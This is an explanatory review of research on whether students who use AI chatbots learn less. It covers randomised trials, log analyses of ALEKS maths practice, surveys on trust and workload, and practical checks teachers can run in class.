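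The quoting result is easier to understand, since people will struggle to quote sentences they didn't write. But reciting a sentence is a poor test of whether someone understood the argument. The Google group also quoted as well as the group without tools, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that any outside help creates a cognitive debt. The paper gives conflicting accounts of which group quoted more accurately in the fourth session.

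The study gives some reason to think that people engage differently when ChatGPT helps them write. It doesn't show that AI damages the brain, and Kosmyna has said that it doesn't. It also can't identify substitution, because the researchers didn't divide the writing into parts such as finding ideas and drafting, a limitation they acknowledge on the *Your Brain on ChatGPT* project website. Weaker connectivity could therefore mean that a student skipped either working out the argument or just typing it.

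### Cost, intrusiveness and proof

| Measure | Cost to a school | Intrusiveness | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offloading Score | High: recording software and AI analysis of each session | Very high: captures whatever is on the screen | Roughly how many steps AI saved | Whether those steps were target work |
| Version history | Almost none | Low to moderate: shows abandoned drafts | That a block of text arrived all at once | Where the text or the ideas came from |
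| Keystroke log | Moderate: needs software and someone to interpret it | High: records every key press | How the student produced the text | Whether she was writing up AI's ideas |
| AI-text detector | Low | Low to moderate: an outside company may receive the essay | That AI probably produced the wording | Who did the thinking |
| Self-rated effort | Almost none | Low | That one group felt it worked less hard than another | Which work was easier, and whether that matters |
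| EEG | Very high: equipment and specialists | Very high | That brain activity differed between groups | What any one student skipped or learned |

Version history gives a teacher the most information about a single essay for the least money and intrusion. Davalos and Zhang recommend that the teacher and student go through the timeline together. If 400 words appeared in Nadia's document at 9.40 p.m., she may be able to show the notes app where she drafted them. If she can't, the teacher still doesn't know whether the words came from a chatbot, a friend or a draft she has since deleted.

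## Testing what students can do without AI

A teacher who can't tell how Nadia produced her essay can still check whether she can compare two sources by having her compare two new ones without a chatbot. This kind of unaided test measures what a student can do now, whereas chat logs and keystrokes record how she worked. Someone has to proctor the test, supervising it so that using AI is difficult or likely to be noticed.

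The test result alone doesn't show why Nadia did well or badly. If she did badly, she may have let AI do her target work, or she may have done all of it herself and still not understood. If she did well, she may have learned from writing the essay, or she may have already known how to do it and had the chatbot write every word.

### The gap between homework and exam marks

Schools can easily compare homework and exam marks because they already have both, but the difference does not by itself show the effect of AI. If a maths class averages 85% on homework and 62% in the exam, the 23-point gap may have other causes.

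But a gap between homework and exam results can also have many causes that predate AI. Homework usually covers one topic that the teacher has just taught, while an exam mixes a whole term's topics. At home, students have their notes and no time limit, and some have help from a parent, tutor or friend. In the exam, some are so nervous that they forget things they know. A large gap may therefore reflect anxiety rather than AI use, and a student who had AI do his homework may show no gap because he learned the material in lessons.

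A gap between homework and exam scores is informative only if we know how large it would have been without AI. A school can estimate this from the same course in 2022, as long as the homework and the exam haven't changed since. Researchers can get a better estimate by randomly assigning which students get AI, or by comparing questions that AI can easily answer with questions that it can't.

### Practising maths with a chatbot

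The best-known randomised experiment, which Lodge cites, took place at one Turkish high school in autumn 2023. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues ran it with nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes. They describe it in *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, which a journal published in 2025 under a longer title.

Each class had four 90-minute sessions. In each one, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students worked on practice problems, and then they took a closed-book exam. Every exam problem used the same idea as one of the practice problems. Classes differed only in what students could use during practice. Some had just their textbook and notes. Others also had "GPT Base", a chat interface much like ChatGPT, or "GPT Tutor", which had the correct solutions and teachers' notes on common mistakes, and gave hints instead of answers. Practice and exam scores both counted towards students' grades.

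The table gives scores out of 100, calculated from the average of the group without AI and the estimated effect of each tool.

| Group | Practice, with help | Exam, alone | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 | +3.7 |
| GPT Base | 42.1 | 26.7 | −15.4 |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 | −32.8 |

In relative terms, GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%, a loss of about 5 points out of 100. GPT Tutor raised practice scores by 127% and had no detectable effect on exam scores.

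The last column shows why subtracting exam marks from homework marks is an unreliable way to find offloading. The biggest drop was in the GPT Tutor classes, which learned about as much as the classes without AI, so a school that relied on this gap would have suspected the wrong students.

Bastani and colleagues considered two explanations for the harm GPT Base did. It may have taught students wrong methods, because GPT-4 got the practice problems right only 51% of the time. Or students may have used it as a crutch, as their most common message was "What is the answer?" On problems where GPT Base often reasoned wrongly, practice scores fell sharply, but scores on the matching exam problems didn't fall significantly more than scores on other exam problems. This suggests that students used it as a crutch, so the much more accurate models they have now wouldn't necessarily remove the harm, because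 students can still copy correct answers.

Students who had used GPT Base did worse in the exam but didn't think they had done worse or learned less. Those who had used GPT Tutor thought they had done significantly better than they had. This is good evidence for the illusion of competence that Lodge and Loble describe, and another reason not to rely on questionnaires.

The exam came straight after the practice, so the experiment doesn't show whether the loss lasted. Unlike GPT Base, GPT Tutor both withheld answers and had correct solutions to draw on, so the experiment also can't show how much the hints themselves mattered.

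### Giving up sooner

People may also do badly without AI because they stop trying. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,222 American adults online for three experiments, each lasting about 15 minutes. Some participants worked through a series of problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar, where they could type "answer?" and get the solution, while others worked without AI. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning, and everyone tried three more problems alone.

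Participants could skip problems and lost no money for wrong answers, so Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a sign that a person has given up.

| Task | People analysed | Solved alone, after AI | Solved alone, no AI before | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, no AI before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, with a pretest | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
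| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first row exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, but almost anyone could solve three with GPT-5 in the sidebar. This rule and an attention check removed 43 of the 163 people without AI and only 6 of the 191 with it, so more of the weaker participants stayed in the AI group. The researchers acknowledge this problem, and in their second experiment they used a pretest without AI to decide whom to exclude. The difference in solve rates shrank from 17 points to 6. The difference in skipping was no longer significant, though it was significant again in the reading experiment.

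How people used the AI seemed to affect how well they did without it. In the second experiment, 61% of those with AI said they had mainly used it to get answers, and they later solved 65% of the problems when working alone. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, almost the same share as people without AI. The groups had done about equally well on the pretest. But people chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for answers may already have cared less about fractions.

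A skipped problem counts as unsolved, so these solve rates measure willingness to try as well as ability. This is true of most unaided tests, especially those with nothing at stake. Adults earning a few dollars have little reason to struggle with fractions, while a student being graded may try harder. Liu and colleagues also tested people immediately, so nobody knows whether the effect would have lasted until the next day.

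### Better essays without more knowledge

AI can improve students' work without increasing or reducing what they learn from it. In *Beware of Metacognitive Laziness*, Fan, Tang and colleagues (2024) had 117 university students read some material, write an essay and then revise it. They randomly assigned students to revise with ChatGPT, a human writing expert, a set of automated writing checks or no extra help. ChatGPT could advise on the essay but not write it.

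The ChatGPT group's essays improved by about two points more than those of each of the other groups. The groups didn't differ significantly in their gains on a ten-question knowledge test, or in their scores on a second test in which they had to apply the ideas to a different field.

The researchers use "metacognitive laziness" to mean depending on AI to plan, monitor and evaluate one's work. Their evidence comes from logs of clicks and keystrokes. Students with ChatGPT tended to move between the chatbot and their draft, while students with no extra help moved between the reading and their draft. This looks like offloading, but the evidence for laziness is weaker than the title suggests. The ChatGPT group checked the instructions and marking criteria more often than the group with no help, and the two groups didn't differ in planning or monitoring. The students who talked to a human expert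 also read less.

*Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI* (2026) argues that students who hand over their planning and checking to AI may lose intrinsic motivation because they play a smaller part in the task. Fan and colleagues measured motivation afterwards and found no significant difference between the groups.

The study found no difference in knowledge, but it was too small to rule one out. With about 30 students in each group, it had a good chance of detecting only a fairly large effect, of roughly 0.7 standard deviations, which would move an average student past about three-quarters of the others. It could easily have missed a loss as small as the one in Turkey, or a gain of the same size.

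### Trials in which AI helped students learn

In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), Contractor and Reyes describe a trial in which ordinary chatbots improved learning. They gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. They allowed AI in half the computer labs and banned it in the rest. Everyone then took a short test without help.

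Students in the labs that allowed AI scored 6.7 percentage points higher, or 0.27 standard deviations. A week later they were still 5.1 points ahead, about three-quarters of the original gain. Access to AI also led more students to break the rules on the first test, but the researchers calculate that this explains at most a modest part of the gain. The test had five multiple-choice questions, so the average gain was about a third of a question.

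When the students all wrote a second essay without AI a week later, those who had used it before wrote in a better style and kept closer to the question. Again, how they had used AI seemed to matter. Students who had mainly asked for explanations kept their gains in test scores. Those who had mainly used AI to draft text wrote better essays at the time, but lost that advantage when they wrote alone. As in Liu and colleagues' experiment, the students chose for themselves how to use AI.

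One likely reason open access to a chatbot helped here and hurt in Turkey is that the students had different work to do. The American students had to understand new material, and reading a clear explanation is a reasonable way to do that. They spent less time writing and more time reading and searching. The Turkish students had to practise a procedure they had already seen, and getting answers from a chatbot replaced that practice.

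This can't be the whole explanation, because chatbots can also hinder people who are trying to learn something new. *Learning by Chatting?* (Mittal, Blodgett and Liao, 2026) asked adults to spend at least ten minutes a day for eight days learning about nutrition, using either ChatGPT or Google with its AI summaries removed. The ChatGPT group did worse on average in a later test, especially on questions that asked them to apply or evaluate what they had learned. People using Google had to choose between sources and compare them, which may have been useful practice. In Contractor and Reyes's trial, the students with AI could also use ordinary sources, whereas Mittal and colleagues assigned each person only one tool.

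Help written by AI can also work well when students don't control what it does. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, 274 people practised maths with help written by ChatGPT, help written by human tutors or no help. The gain was 17% with ChatGPT's help and 1.85% with none. Gains with ChatGPT's help and human tutors' help didn't differ significantly.

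### What 52 causal studies add up to

In November 2026, Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford University updated their *Evidence Base Review* of AI in education. They judged that 52 of the 1,686 papers in their collection gave strong evidence of cause and effect, and 42 of those were about tools for students. An AI model did the first round of screening for the update, and researchers read the papers that passed. Most papers in the collection are preprints, and most of the new studies took place in universities.

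Walker and colleagues conclude that AI seems better for learning when students use it to understand material than when they use it to produce work, but that neither use improves learning consistently. Their summaries of individual trials show how much the results vary:

| Students | What AI did | Result without AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1,423 pupils in Sierra Leone | Guided pairs through maths lessons that teachers planned, for eight weeks | Gain of 0.258 standard deviations |
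| 6,997 American pupils aged about 11 to 14 | Gave hints and explanations during maths practice | No overall gain on a later test |
| 155 American university students | Gave feedback on mathematical proofs | Better homework, no significant change in exam scores |
| 344 English pupils aged 14 and 15 | Answered questions about two texts | Worse understanding than pupils who took notes |
| 85 Brazilian undergraduates | Helped them prepare a presentation | Lower scores on a surprise test 45 days later |

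The gain in Sierra Leone would move an average pupil to about the 60th percentile of the class, but the teachers set the objectives and led the discussions, so we can't infer from it what would happen if pupils used the same tool at home. The Brazilian result may be partly due to study time, because the students with ChatGPT prepared for 3.2 hours and the others for 5.8. The American university students are another case where the gap between homework and exam marks widened even though AI had no detectable effect on learning.

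Hints don't always help students learn more than answers do. In a trial with 199 American college students, those who immediately got the right answer and an explanation did better on the later test than those whose chatbot began with encouragement and hints. An answer with an explanation can serve as a worked example if the student reads it.

Walker and colleagues warn that the studies differ in so many ways that nobody can be sure the results are due to how students used AI. They also found no evidence on whether any gains last long term. Most trials test students within a week or so, so they don't measure effects over a whole year.

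### Ten years of online maths practice

In the largest study of students' ordinary behaviour, Rismanchian and colleagues analysed 3.2 million records of students learning topics on ALEKS, an online maths program that adapts to each student, between 2015 and 2025. Four of the five researchers work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS, and the fifth has been an intern there. The findings aren't obviously good for the company's business, since they suggest that students can get credit on ALEKS for things they don't know. But the researchers also recommend using more problems that are hard to complete with AI, and ALEKS already has many of these.

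Researchers compared how long students spent on two kinds of maths problem. A student can copy a word problem into a chatbot and paste back the answer within seconds. In a graph problem, she has to read a plot and move parts of it on the screen, which a text chatbot couldn't do for her. After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the time students spent on word problems fell relative to graph problems, as expected if they were using chatbots. If they had become quicker at maths, or if the program had changed, both kinds should have been affected.

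| Students | Change in time on word problems, relative to graph problems | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Grade 5 (age 10 or 11) | −1.3% | −8.8% to +6.7% |
| Middle school | −9.0% | −14.9% to −2.9% |
| High school | −31.3% | −37.3% to −25.4% |
| College | −26.9% | −34.2% to −19.0% |

These are total changes over eleven quarters, or nearly three years. The researchers estimated the change per quarter on a logarithmic scale, where a steady percentage fall becomes a straight line. For college students the slope was −0.0284, so the total is

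exp(11 × −0.0284) − 1 ≈ −0.268

or a fall of 26.8%. The published figure of 26.9% comes from the unrounded slope, −0.02844. Each quarter's fall is about 2.8%, but eleven of them don't add up to 31%, because each one applies to a time that has already shrunk. A word problem that used to take ten minutes would now take a little over seven, if graph problems still took as long as before.

The pattern by age is consistent with AI being the cause, because older students do more of their work unsupervised and can get to a chatbot more easily. In Grade 5, the estimated fall of 1.3% is too small to distinguish from no change, but the interval includes a fall of nearly 9%.

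Before ChatGPT, college and high school students had been getting slightly slower at word problems relative to graph problems. If that trend would otherwise have continued, the true falls were larger, about 36% for college students and 37% for high school students.

The 27% fall is an average, so some students may have sped up much more than others. If pasting a problem into a chatbot cut the time spent on it to a tenth, pasting about one problem in seven would produce the whole college result, with everyone working as before on the rest. Rismanchian and colleagues cite a smaller study of 70 undergraduates in which use was similarly uneven, with about 20% relying heavily on AI for every written assignment in a philosophy course.

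### The same problems under supervision

Rismanchian and colleagues looked at a placement test that more than 400 American colleges use to decide which maths course new students can take. Some students take it in a supervised test centre and others take it at home. In 12.2 million responses, the time spent on word problems relative to graph problems fell by 11.6% without supervision and did not change with supervision (interval −3.0% to +3.1%). This is strong evidence that the faster work depends on access to something supervisors would notice, because a general improvement in students' reading or maths would have shown up in the test centres too.

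The researchers also checked whether students still knew the material. About one in thirty test questions is an extra that the program chooses at random, regardless of how well the student is doing. In supervised tests, students' odds of answering these extra questions correctly fell by 25% for word problems relative to graph problems.

Odds are not the same as a percentage of students or of marks. They are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

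odds = p / (1 − p)

If 60% of answers are correct, the odds of a correct answer are 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5. A 25% fall in the odds, which is an odds ratio of 0.75, lowers them to 1.125. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds converts them back to a percentage, and 1.125 / 2.125 is about 53%. The share of correct answers therefore falls by about 7 percentage points, not 25. The same odds ratio would lower 90% correct to about 87%.

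Student performance on word problems fell relative to graph problems in supervised tests but rose in unsupervised ones. In the unsupervised tests, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem rose by 85% relative to graph problems, enough to raise a score of 60% correct to about 74%.

Rismanchian and colleagues interpret this as a sign of cognitive surrender, Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave's term for adopting an AI's answer as one's own with little scrutiny. They think students accepted AI answers this way on their practice problems and therefore knew less later.

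### How far the ALEKS results can be trusted

The study gives good evidence that many students used AI on unsupervised word problems, though the researchers never saw anyone do it. Students sped up only after ChatGPT's release, only on problems they could paste into a chatbot, only without supervision, and mainly in high school and college. This pattern is hard to explain another way. The study doesn't show how carefully students read the AI's answers, so calling their behavior "surrender" is an interpretation.

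The evidence that students learned less is weaker. It comes from 6,698 answers to 66 questions over more than five years, or fewer than five answers per question in an average quarter. The odds ratio is 0.75, with a 95% interval from 0.56 to 0.98. For a question that 60% of students used to get right, the share could have fallen to anywhere between 46% and 59.5%.

The p-value was 0.037, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. As a check, the researchers randomly shuffled the labels "word problem" and "graph problem" among the questions 1,000 times. An effect as large appeared by chance in 5.6% of the shuffles, just above the threshold. When they shuffled labels only among questions of similar difficulty, the figure was 2.7%. The result is suggestive and agrees with the Turkish experiment, but it needs repeating with more data.

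The practice records and the placement results come from different groups of students, so nobody can check whether those who rushed their practice are the ones who later got the questions wrong. Rismanchian and colleagues argue that the opposite results with and without supervision rule out other explanations. But students at home may have scored higher because they used AI during the test, and students in the test centres may have scored lower for an unrelated reason.

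Weaker reading is one possible explanation. Word problems require more reading than graph problems, so if new students read less well than earlier ones, perhaps because of pandemic school closures, their scores on supervised word problems would have fallen whether or not they used AI. The researchers found that excluding the pandemic quarters made little difference, but the remaining data still included students who missed school in 2020 and reached college in 2024. However, poor reading should also have slowed students down in the supervised tests, and they did not slow down.

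The comparison will also become less useful as AI improves. It works only if chatbots can't do graph problems, and Rismanchian and colleagues note that newer models can interpret images and control a web browser. Once students can hand over graph problems too, someone who repeats the study could find a smaller difference between the two kinds of problem and wrongly conclude that students have gone back to doing their own work.

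### Running a small check in class

A teacher doesn't need millions of records to find out whether an assignment taught what it was supposed to. After Nadia's class hands in the essays on the coal strike, her teacher could set a 20-minute check:

1. Pick one part of the target work, such as judging which of two sources is more trustworthy.
2. Find new material. Two short accounts of a different event will do, so that nobody can recite the essay they handed in. Bastani and colleagues did the same by matching each exam problem with a practice problem.
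3. Remove difficulties that have nothing to do with the goal. Explain hard words, ignore grammar, allow enough time and keep every student's usual accommodations.
4. Tell the class beforehand, and give them a reason to try. Liu and colleagues' participants could skip problems at no cost, and many did.
5. Hide the names and mark the answers by the same criteria as the essay.

A similar check before the assignment lets the teacher see whether students improved. Without it, the teacher can't tell a student who learned a lot from one who could already do the work.

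| Essay | Check | Possible explanations | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | She did the work, or could do it already | None, or something harder |
| Good | Poor | AI or a person did the target work, or she was nervous, ill or short of time | Ask her to talk through her essay, then check again |
| Poor | Poor | She hasn't learned it yet, with or without AI | Teach it again |
| Poor | Good | She understands it but didn't put effort into the essay, or finds long writing hard | Look at what went wrong with the essay |

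A single short test gives little information about one student. A student who can answer 70% of questions on a topic will still get two or fewer right on a five-question quiz about one time in six. In a class of 30 such students, bad luck alone would make about five seem not to know the material. With ten questions, the chance that such a student gets four or fewer right is about one in twenty.

The class average is steadier, but it needs a comparison too. Nadia's teacher could borrow the idea behind the ALEKS study and test two skills from the same unit: judging sources, which students practised at home, and placing events in order, which they practised only in class. If students do badly on both, the teaching or the check was probably too hard. If they do badly only on the skill they practised at home, and earlier classes didn't, the homework is more likely to be the problem.

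A more ambitious teacher could run a small experiment. Half the class, chosen at random, practises one topic in school without AI while the other half practises it at home as usual, and the halves swap for the next topic. Everyone takes the same test after each topic. With 15 students in each half, only a large difference would stand out from ordinary variation, so it would be worth pooling results with colleagues who run the same experiment in the same course.

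## Which students are most at risk

A class average can hide large differences between students, so a school that wants to help has to decide where to start. "At risk" can mean three things:

1. A student is likely to hand over target work.
2. She loses more learning than other students when she does.
3. She is unlikely to notice the loss.

A student can be at risk in one way and not in another. Suppose Tom has a chatbot compare sources for him every week. He can already do this well, so he loses little. Aisha uses the chatbot only once, but in the only week when the class practises the skill, so she misses nearly all the practice. Ben misses as much as Aisha but feels sure he has understood, so he doesn't go back to it before the exam. A school that counts AI use would help Tom first, although he needs help least.

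The evidence also varies in strength. An experiment can show that AI caused a loss, a study that follows students over time can show what came first, and a one-off survey can show only that two things go together. Even in an experiment, researchers can randomly assign students to use a chatbot, but they can't randomly assign age or personality. So if low-attaining students lose more, the reason may be something that tends to go with low attainment, such as having less time to study.

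### Age and stage

Older students seem more likely to hand work over to AI, but younger students may lose more when they do. In the ALEKS records, the shift towards solving word problems faster was large in high school and college but too small to detect in Grade 5.

The best evidence on losses comes from Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), who followed 26,811 Chinese students in grades 7 to 12 for 30 months. They compared changes in students' scores after they started using AI with changes in the scores of students who hadn't started yet. Homework scores rose by 18%, but scores in monthly closed-book exams fell by 20% within six months. Scores fell by 18% in high school entrance exams and by 24% in college entrance exams, and the full loss took about two years to appear. The losses were especially large for junior students, high achievers and boys.

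The Decoder's *A 26,000-student study shows AI's hidden learning cost takes two full years* points out that these figures rely on students' own reports of when they started using AI, and on the assumption that users and non-users would otherwise have developed alike. But a boy who turns to AI because he has lost interest in school would probably have slipped without it.

Age seems to matter little among university students. In *University students’ overreliance on generative AI feedback in the learning process*, Guo and Dong (2026) surveyed 600 Chinese undergraduates and found no significant relationship between age and overreliance. Lodge and Loble cite Gerlich's survey as evidence that younger people depend on AI more, but it covered a wide range of adults, so it can't show how a 12-year-old differs from a 17-year-old.

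### Prior knowledge and attainment

Weaker students might be expected to lose more, because they know too little to check what the AI tells them. The evidence is split.

*Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education* (2026) found that students from higher-ranked universities, or with more prior knowledge, tended to question the AI and take the initiative, and they gained more from using it. Students who engaged little with the AI didn't improve significantly, and some did worse than similar students without AI.

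*Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (2026) found that students with high grades improved when they studied with AI, but no more than students with lower grades did. Novices who were good at working with AI gained more than people who already knew the material. Novices who weren't good at it gained much less, although they had the most room to improve.

In a physics experiment, only the weakest students clearly benefited from AI feedback. *How Students Use AI Feedback Matters* (2025) reports that AI recommendations with hints raised scores in the bottom third by 0.67 standard deviations but had no significant effect on the top third or the whole sample. Recommendations with ordinary workbook answers raised the bottom third's scores by a similar 0.74 standard deviations, though that result just missed significance. The gain may therefore have come from targeted practice rather than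 AI. Each third seems to have had only about 40 students, so these estimates are rough.

Strömberg and colleagues' finding that high achievers lost more may differ from these results because of what AI replaced. A strong student who normally learns a lot from her homework loses more by skipping it than a student who used to copy the answers from a friend and now copies them from a chatbot. The three studies in which weaker or stronger students gained also looked at AI as a study aid, whereas the Chinese students used it on ordinary homework. Strong students could gain more from AI when they study with it and lose more when they use it to avoid studying.

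*Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University* (2026) reviews several workplace studies in which AI helped the weakest workers most, and one study of Kenyan entrepreneurs in which it helped the strong and harmed the weak. These studies don't settle which students are most at risk, because they measured how well people worked with AI, not how much they learned. If a chatbot writes everyone's reports, the worst writers' reports will improve most, whether or not those writers learn anything about writing.

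High attainment doesn't seem to help students notice when they have learned less. In the Turkish maths experiment, even high achievers who had used AI were too optimistic about their learning, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education*.

### Trust in AI

People who trust AI more are more likely to accept its mistakes. The best evidence comes from *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026), which reports three experiments using puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In a classic puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

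In the first experiment, 359 people tried seven such puzzles. About a third worked alone, and the rest could consult a chatbot. The researchers had secretly instructed it to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, in an equally confident tone. The third experiment offered some participants 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and told them after each puzzle whether they were right.

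| Experiment | Correct without AI | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third, no rewards or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third, rewards and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

These figures include puzzles on which people could use a chatbot but didn't open it. In the first experiment, people consulted it on just over half the puzzles. When they did, they followed it 93% of the time if it was right and 80% if it was wrong.

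The chatbot also raised people's confidence more than their accuracy. Those who had it rated their confidence at 77% and averaged about 51% accuracy, while those who worked alone rated theirs at 65% and averaged about 46%. Chatbot users' confidence didn't fall significantly when the chatbot gave more wrong answers, which suggests they often failed to notice its mistakes.

Across their experiments, Shaw and Nave compared people who adopted a wrong answer from the chatbot with people who rejected it and solved the puzzle. The odds of adopting the wrong answer were more than four times as high for each additional standard deviation in trust in AI. They were 54% lower for each additional standard deviation in enjoyment of effortful thinking, and 63% lower for each additional standard deviation in score on a two-minute reasoning test.

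The experiments show convincingly that a chatbot's mistakes cause people to make mistakes, but the evidence on who resists those mistakes is weaker. Participants rated their trust after the puzzles, so some may have reported high trust because they had just relied on the chatbot. Many participants were also online volunteers, and nobody tested what participants had learned.

Trust may matter differently in schoolwork because a good chatbot is usually right. A student who trusts it misses the practice but seldom loses marks on her homework, so neither she nor her teacher gets a warning.

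Students with more trust in AI also used it more in *Thinking Less, Trusting More* (Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 299 science, technology, engineering and maths students at five North American universities. A student one standard deviation higher in trust was about 0.64 standard deviations higher in routine AI use. Heavier users reported less reflection on their own understanding (−0.66), less critical thinking (−0.41) and less need to understand why things work (−0.21).

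The students reported their own habits on a single occasion, so those who already reflected less may have been more willing to use AI. Some of the published figures also contain errors, which makes the general pattern more believable than the exact effect sizes. For example, the 95% interval for the indirect link between trust and reflection runs from −0.54 to −0.45, which excludes the estimate of −0.39.

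### Enjoyment of thinking and wish to avoid work

Enjoying effortful thinking seems to give only limited protection. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people who enjoyed it more consulted the chatbot less often, but once they had consulted it, they weren't significantly less likely to follow its advice. In the second experiment, they didn't consult it significantly less often either.

Survey results also conflict. Zhu and colleagues found that students who delegated their core thinking to AI later reported less interest in thinking problems through, but Chang found almost no relationship between enjoying thinking and letting AI make judgements.

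Contractor and Reyes argue that students are more likely to delegate work to AI when they place less value on learning. That value depends on both their own interest and external rewards such as grades and future pay. Even a student who enjoys thinking in general may see no point in a particular assignment. A student who sees a degree mainly as a way to impress employers has more reason to let AI do the work. On this account, she isn't necessarily lazy, and she might delegate less if the course rewarded what she had learned.

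*When Thinking Is Outsourced* (Si, Qi and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 353 Chinese university students and found that motivation was the strongest predictor of how dependent they felt on AI. Students driven more by curiosity than by grades reported less dependence (standardised coefficient −0.35).

But the study measured motivation with only two statements, both about AI. One was about using AI mainly out of curiosity and a wish to understand more, and the other was about using it to finish assignments efficiently and get better grades. A student who says she uses AI out of curiosity is already describing a less dependent way of using it, so some of the relationship may be circular. The average student's curiosity score was also 1.84 times her grades score, which may reflect how students like to see themselves.

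### Workload and difficulty

Students who feel overloaded by their studies report relying on AI more. Guo and Dong asked 600 undergraduates how mentally demanding their studies were, how much of the work they passed to AI, and how readily they accepted its feedback. Students who felt more overloaded reported passing more work to AI, and those who passed on more work accepted its feedback more readily.

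The researchers expected students who monitor their own understanding to respond differently to overload. They split the sample by how much students agreed with a single statement, "Before accepting GAI feedback, I usually evaluate whether it matches my own understanding", and counted even a neutral answer as high monitoring. The table shows standardised coefficients for each group.

| Relationship | Low monitoring | High monitoring |
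|---|---|---|
| Overload and passing work to AI | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Passing work to AI and overreliance | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Overload and overreliance, directly | 0.56 | 0.42 |

Guo and Dong suggest that overload leads poor monitors to rely on AI more directly, while good monitors get there by passing work to it. But the total relationship between overload and overreliance is about the same in both groups. For low monitors, it is

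0.56 + (0.84 × 0.40) ≈ 0.89

and for high monitors it is about 0.84. The study also didn't test whether the groups' coefficients differed by more than chance.

The questionnaires may partly measure one general feeling of struggling and relying on AI, rather than separately measuring how hard students find their work, whether they use AI to help them understand it, and whether they accept what it tells them. A single factor accounted for 51% of the variation in students' answers before the researchers adjusted the analysis to separate the three.

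Experiments on time pressure give mixed results. Padmakumar and colleagues' programmers handed more of their work to AI when they had one hour instead of four. In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, people with 30 seconds per puzzle opened the chatbot on 50% of puzzles, compared with 54% for people without a limit. Thirty seconds may be too short for typing a question to be worthwhile. A student with an essay due at midnight has time to paste the question into a chatbot but perhaps too little to write the essay, so her situation is closer to the programmers'.

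### Confidence

Confidence with technology and confidence in the subject seem to have opposite effects on how much students use AI.

Choudhuri and colleagues found that students who were keener on technology, more comfortable with risk and more confident with computers used AI more. Science and engineering courses often encourage these traits. Heavier use was in turn linked to less reflection, less critical thinking and less need to understand. The indirect relationships between the traits and these outcomes were small, between −0.05 and −0.17, so most keen and confident students won't differ noticeably from other students.

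Experience didn't seem to protect students. The relationships were statistically similar for junior and senior students, and for those with more and less experience with AI. But with only 299 students, the survey could easily have missed a moderate difference.

Other studies report more favorable results for students who feel comfortable with AI. Contractor and Reyes found that those who rated their AI skills highly were more likely to say AI added to their own work and less likely to say it did the work for them. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, novices needed skill with AI to get much benefit from it. A student can be confident with computers without having that skill, which may explain some of the disagreement between studies.

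Students who doubt their ability in the subject also use AI more. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* followed students through a course on mathematical proof that offered two AI interfaces. Students who began the course less confident in their ability used both interfaces more, and students who sent the chatbot more messages scored lower on the next exam.

The messages may not have lowered the scores, because struggling students tend to ask more questions. Students randomly given earlier access to the AI did better on homework but neither significantly better nor worse on the exam. Lack of confidence is therefore stronger evidence that a student will use AI than that she will be harmed by it.

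### Disability and second-language status

None of the three student surveys above compared students by disability or first language, so they can't show whether either group is at greater risk. There is reason to expect both groups to use AI more, but much of that use would be legitimate assistance. Lodge and Loble note that educational technology can help students with disabilities, who make up about a quarter of students in Australian classrooms. A questionnaire that counts all their AI use as offloading will make them look more at risk than they are.

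Students working in a second language could have more trouble noticing what they have missed. A student who can't easily read a miner's diary may not realise that a chatbot's summary left out his main complaint. But a full translation could let her compare the diary with other sources for the first time. To find out which effect is larger, researchers would have to test such students on the work they are meant to learn, in a language they can use well.

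### Family income and access to guided tools

Lodge and Loble warn of a "metacognitive equity gap". They argue that students with more knowledge and better self-regulation can use AI to learn faster, while students without these strengths, who are often already disadvantaged, are more likely to let it replace their learning. They warn that this gap will grow if schools leave students to use AI without guidance.

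The argument is plausible, but the evidence is mostly indirect. Lodge and Loble cite the Turkish experiment as evidence that the harm falls mainly on novices, but that experiment primarily compared different tools in one school. Studying at a higher-ranked university is also not the same as coming from a richer family. The OECD adjusted for socioeconomic status when it compared the PISA scores of students who used AI more and less, but that adjustment doesn't show whether poorer students lose more.

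*Verified, not generated* (2026) gives a more specific reason to expect stronger students to benefit more from studying with general-purpose chatbots. Students have to check whether a chatbot's explanation matches the course and whether its definitions and worked answers are correct, which stronger students can do more easily. If a teacher checks the material first, weaker students can use it safely without already having the knowledge they are trying to acquire.

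Guided tools might therefore matter more to disadvantaged students than access to AI in general. In the Turkish experiment, students who used the tutor that gave hints avoided the loss that the ordinary chatbot caused. Pupils in Sierra Leone gained when teachers planned and led their lessons with AI, so poor students don't necessarily lose from its use. Lodge and Loble also describe a trial in which AI advised human tutors instead of students, and the students of less experienced or lower-rated tutors gained most.

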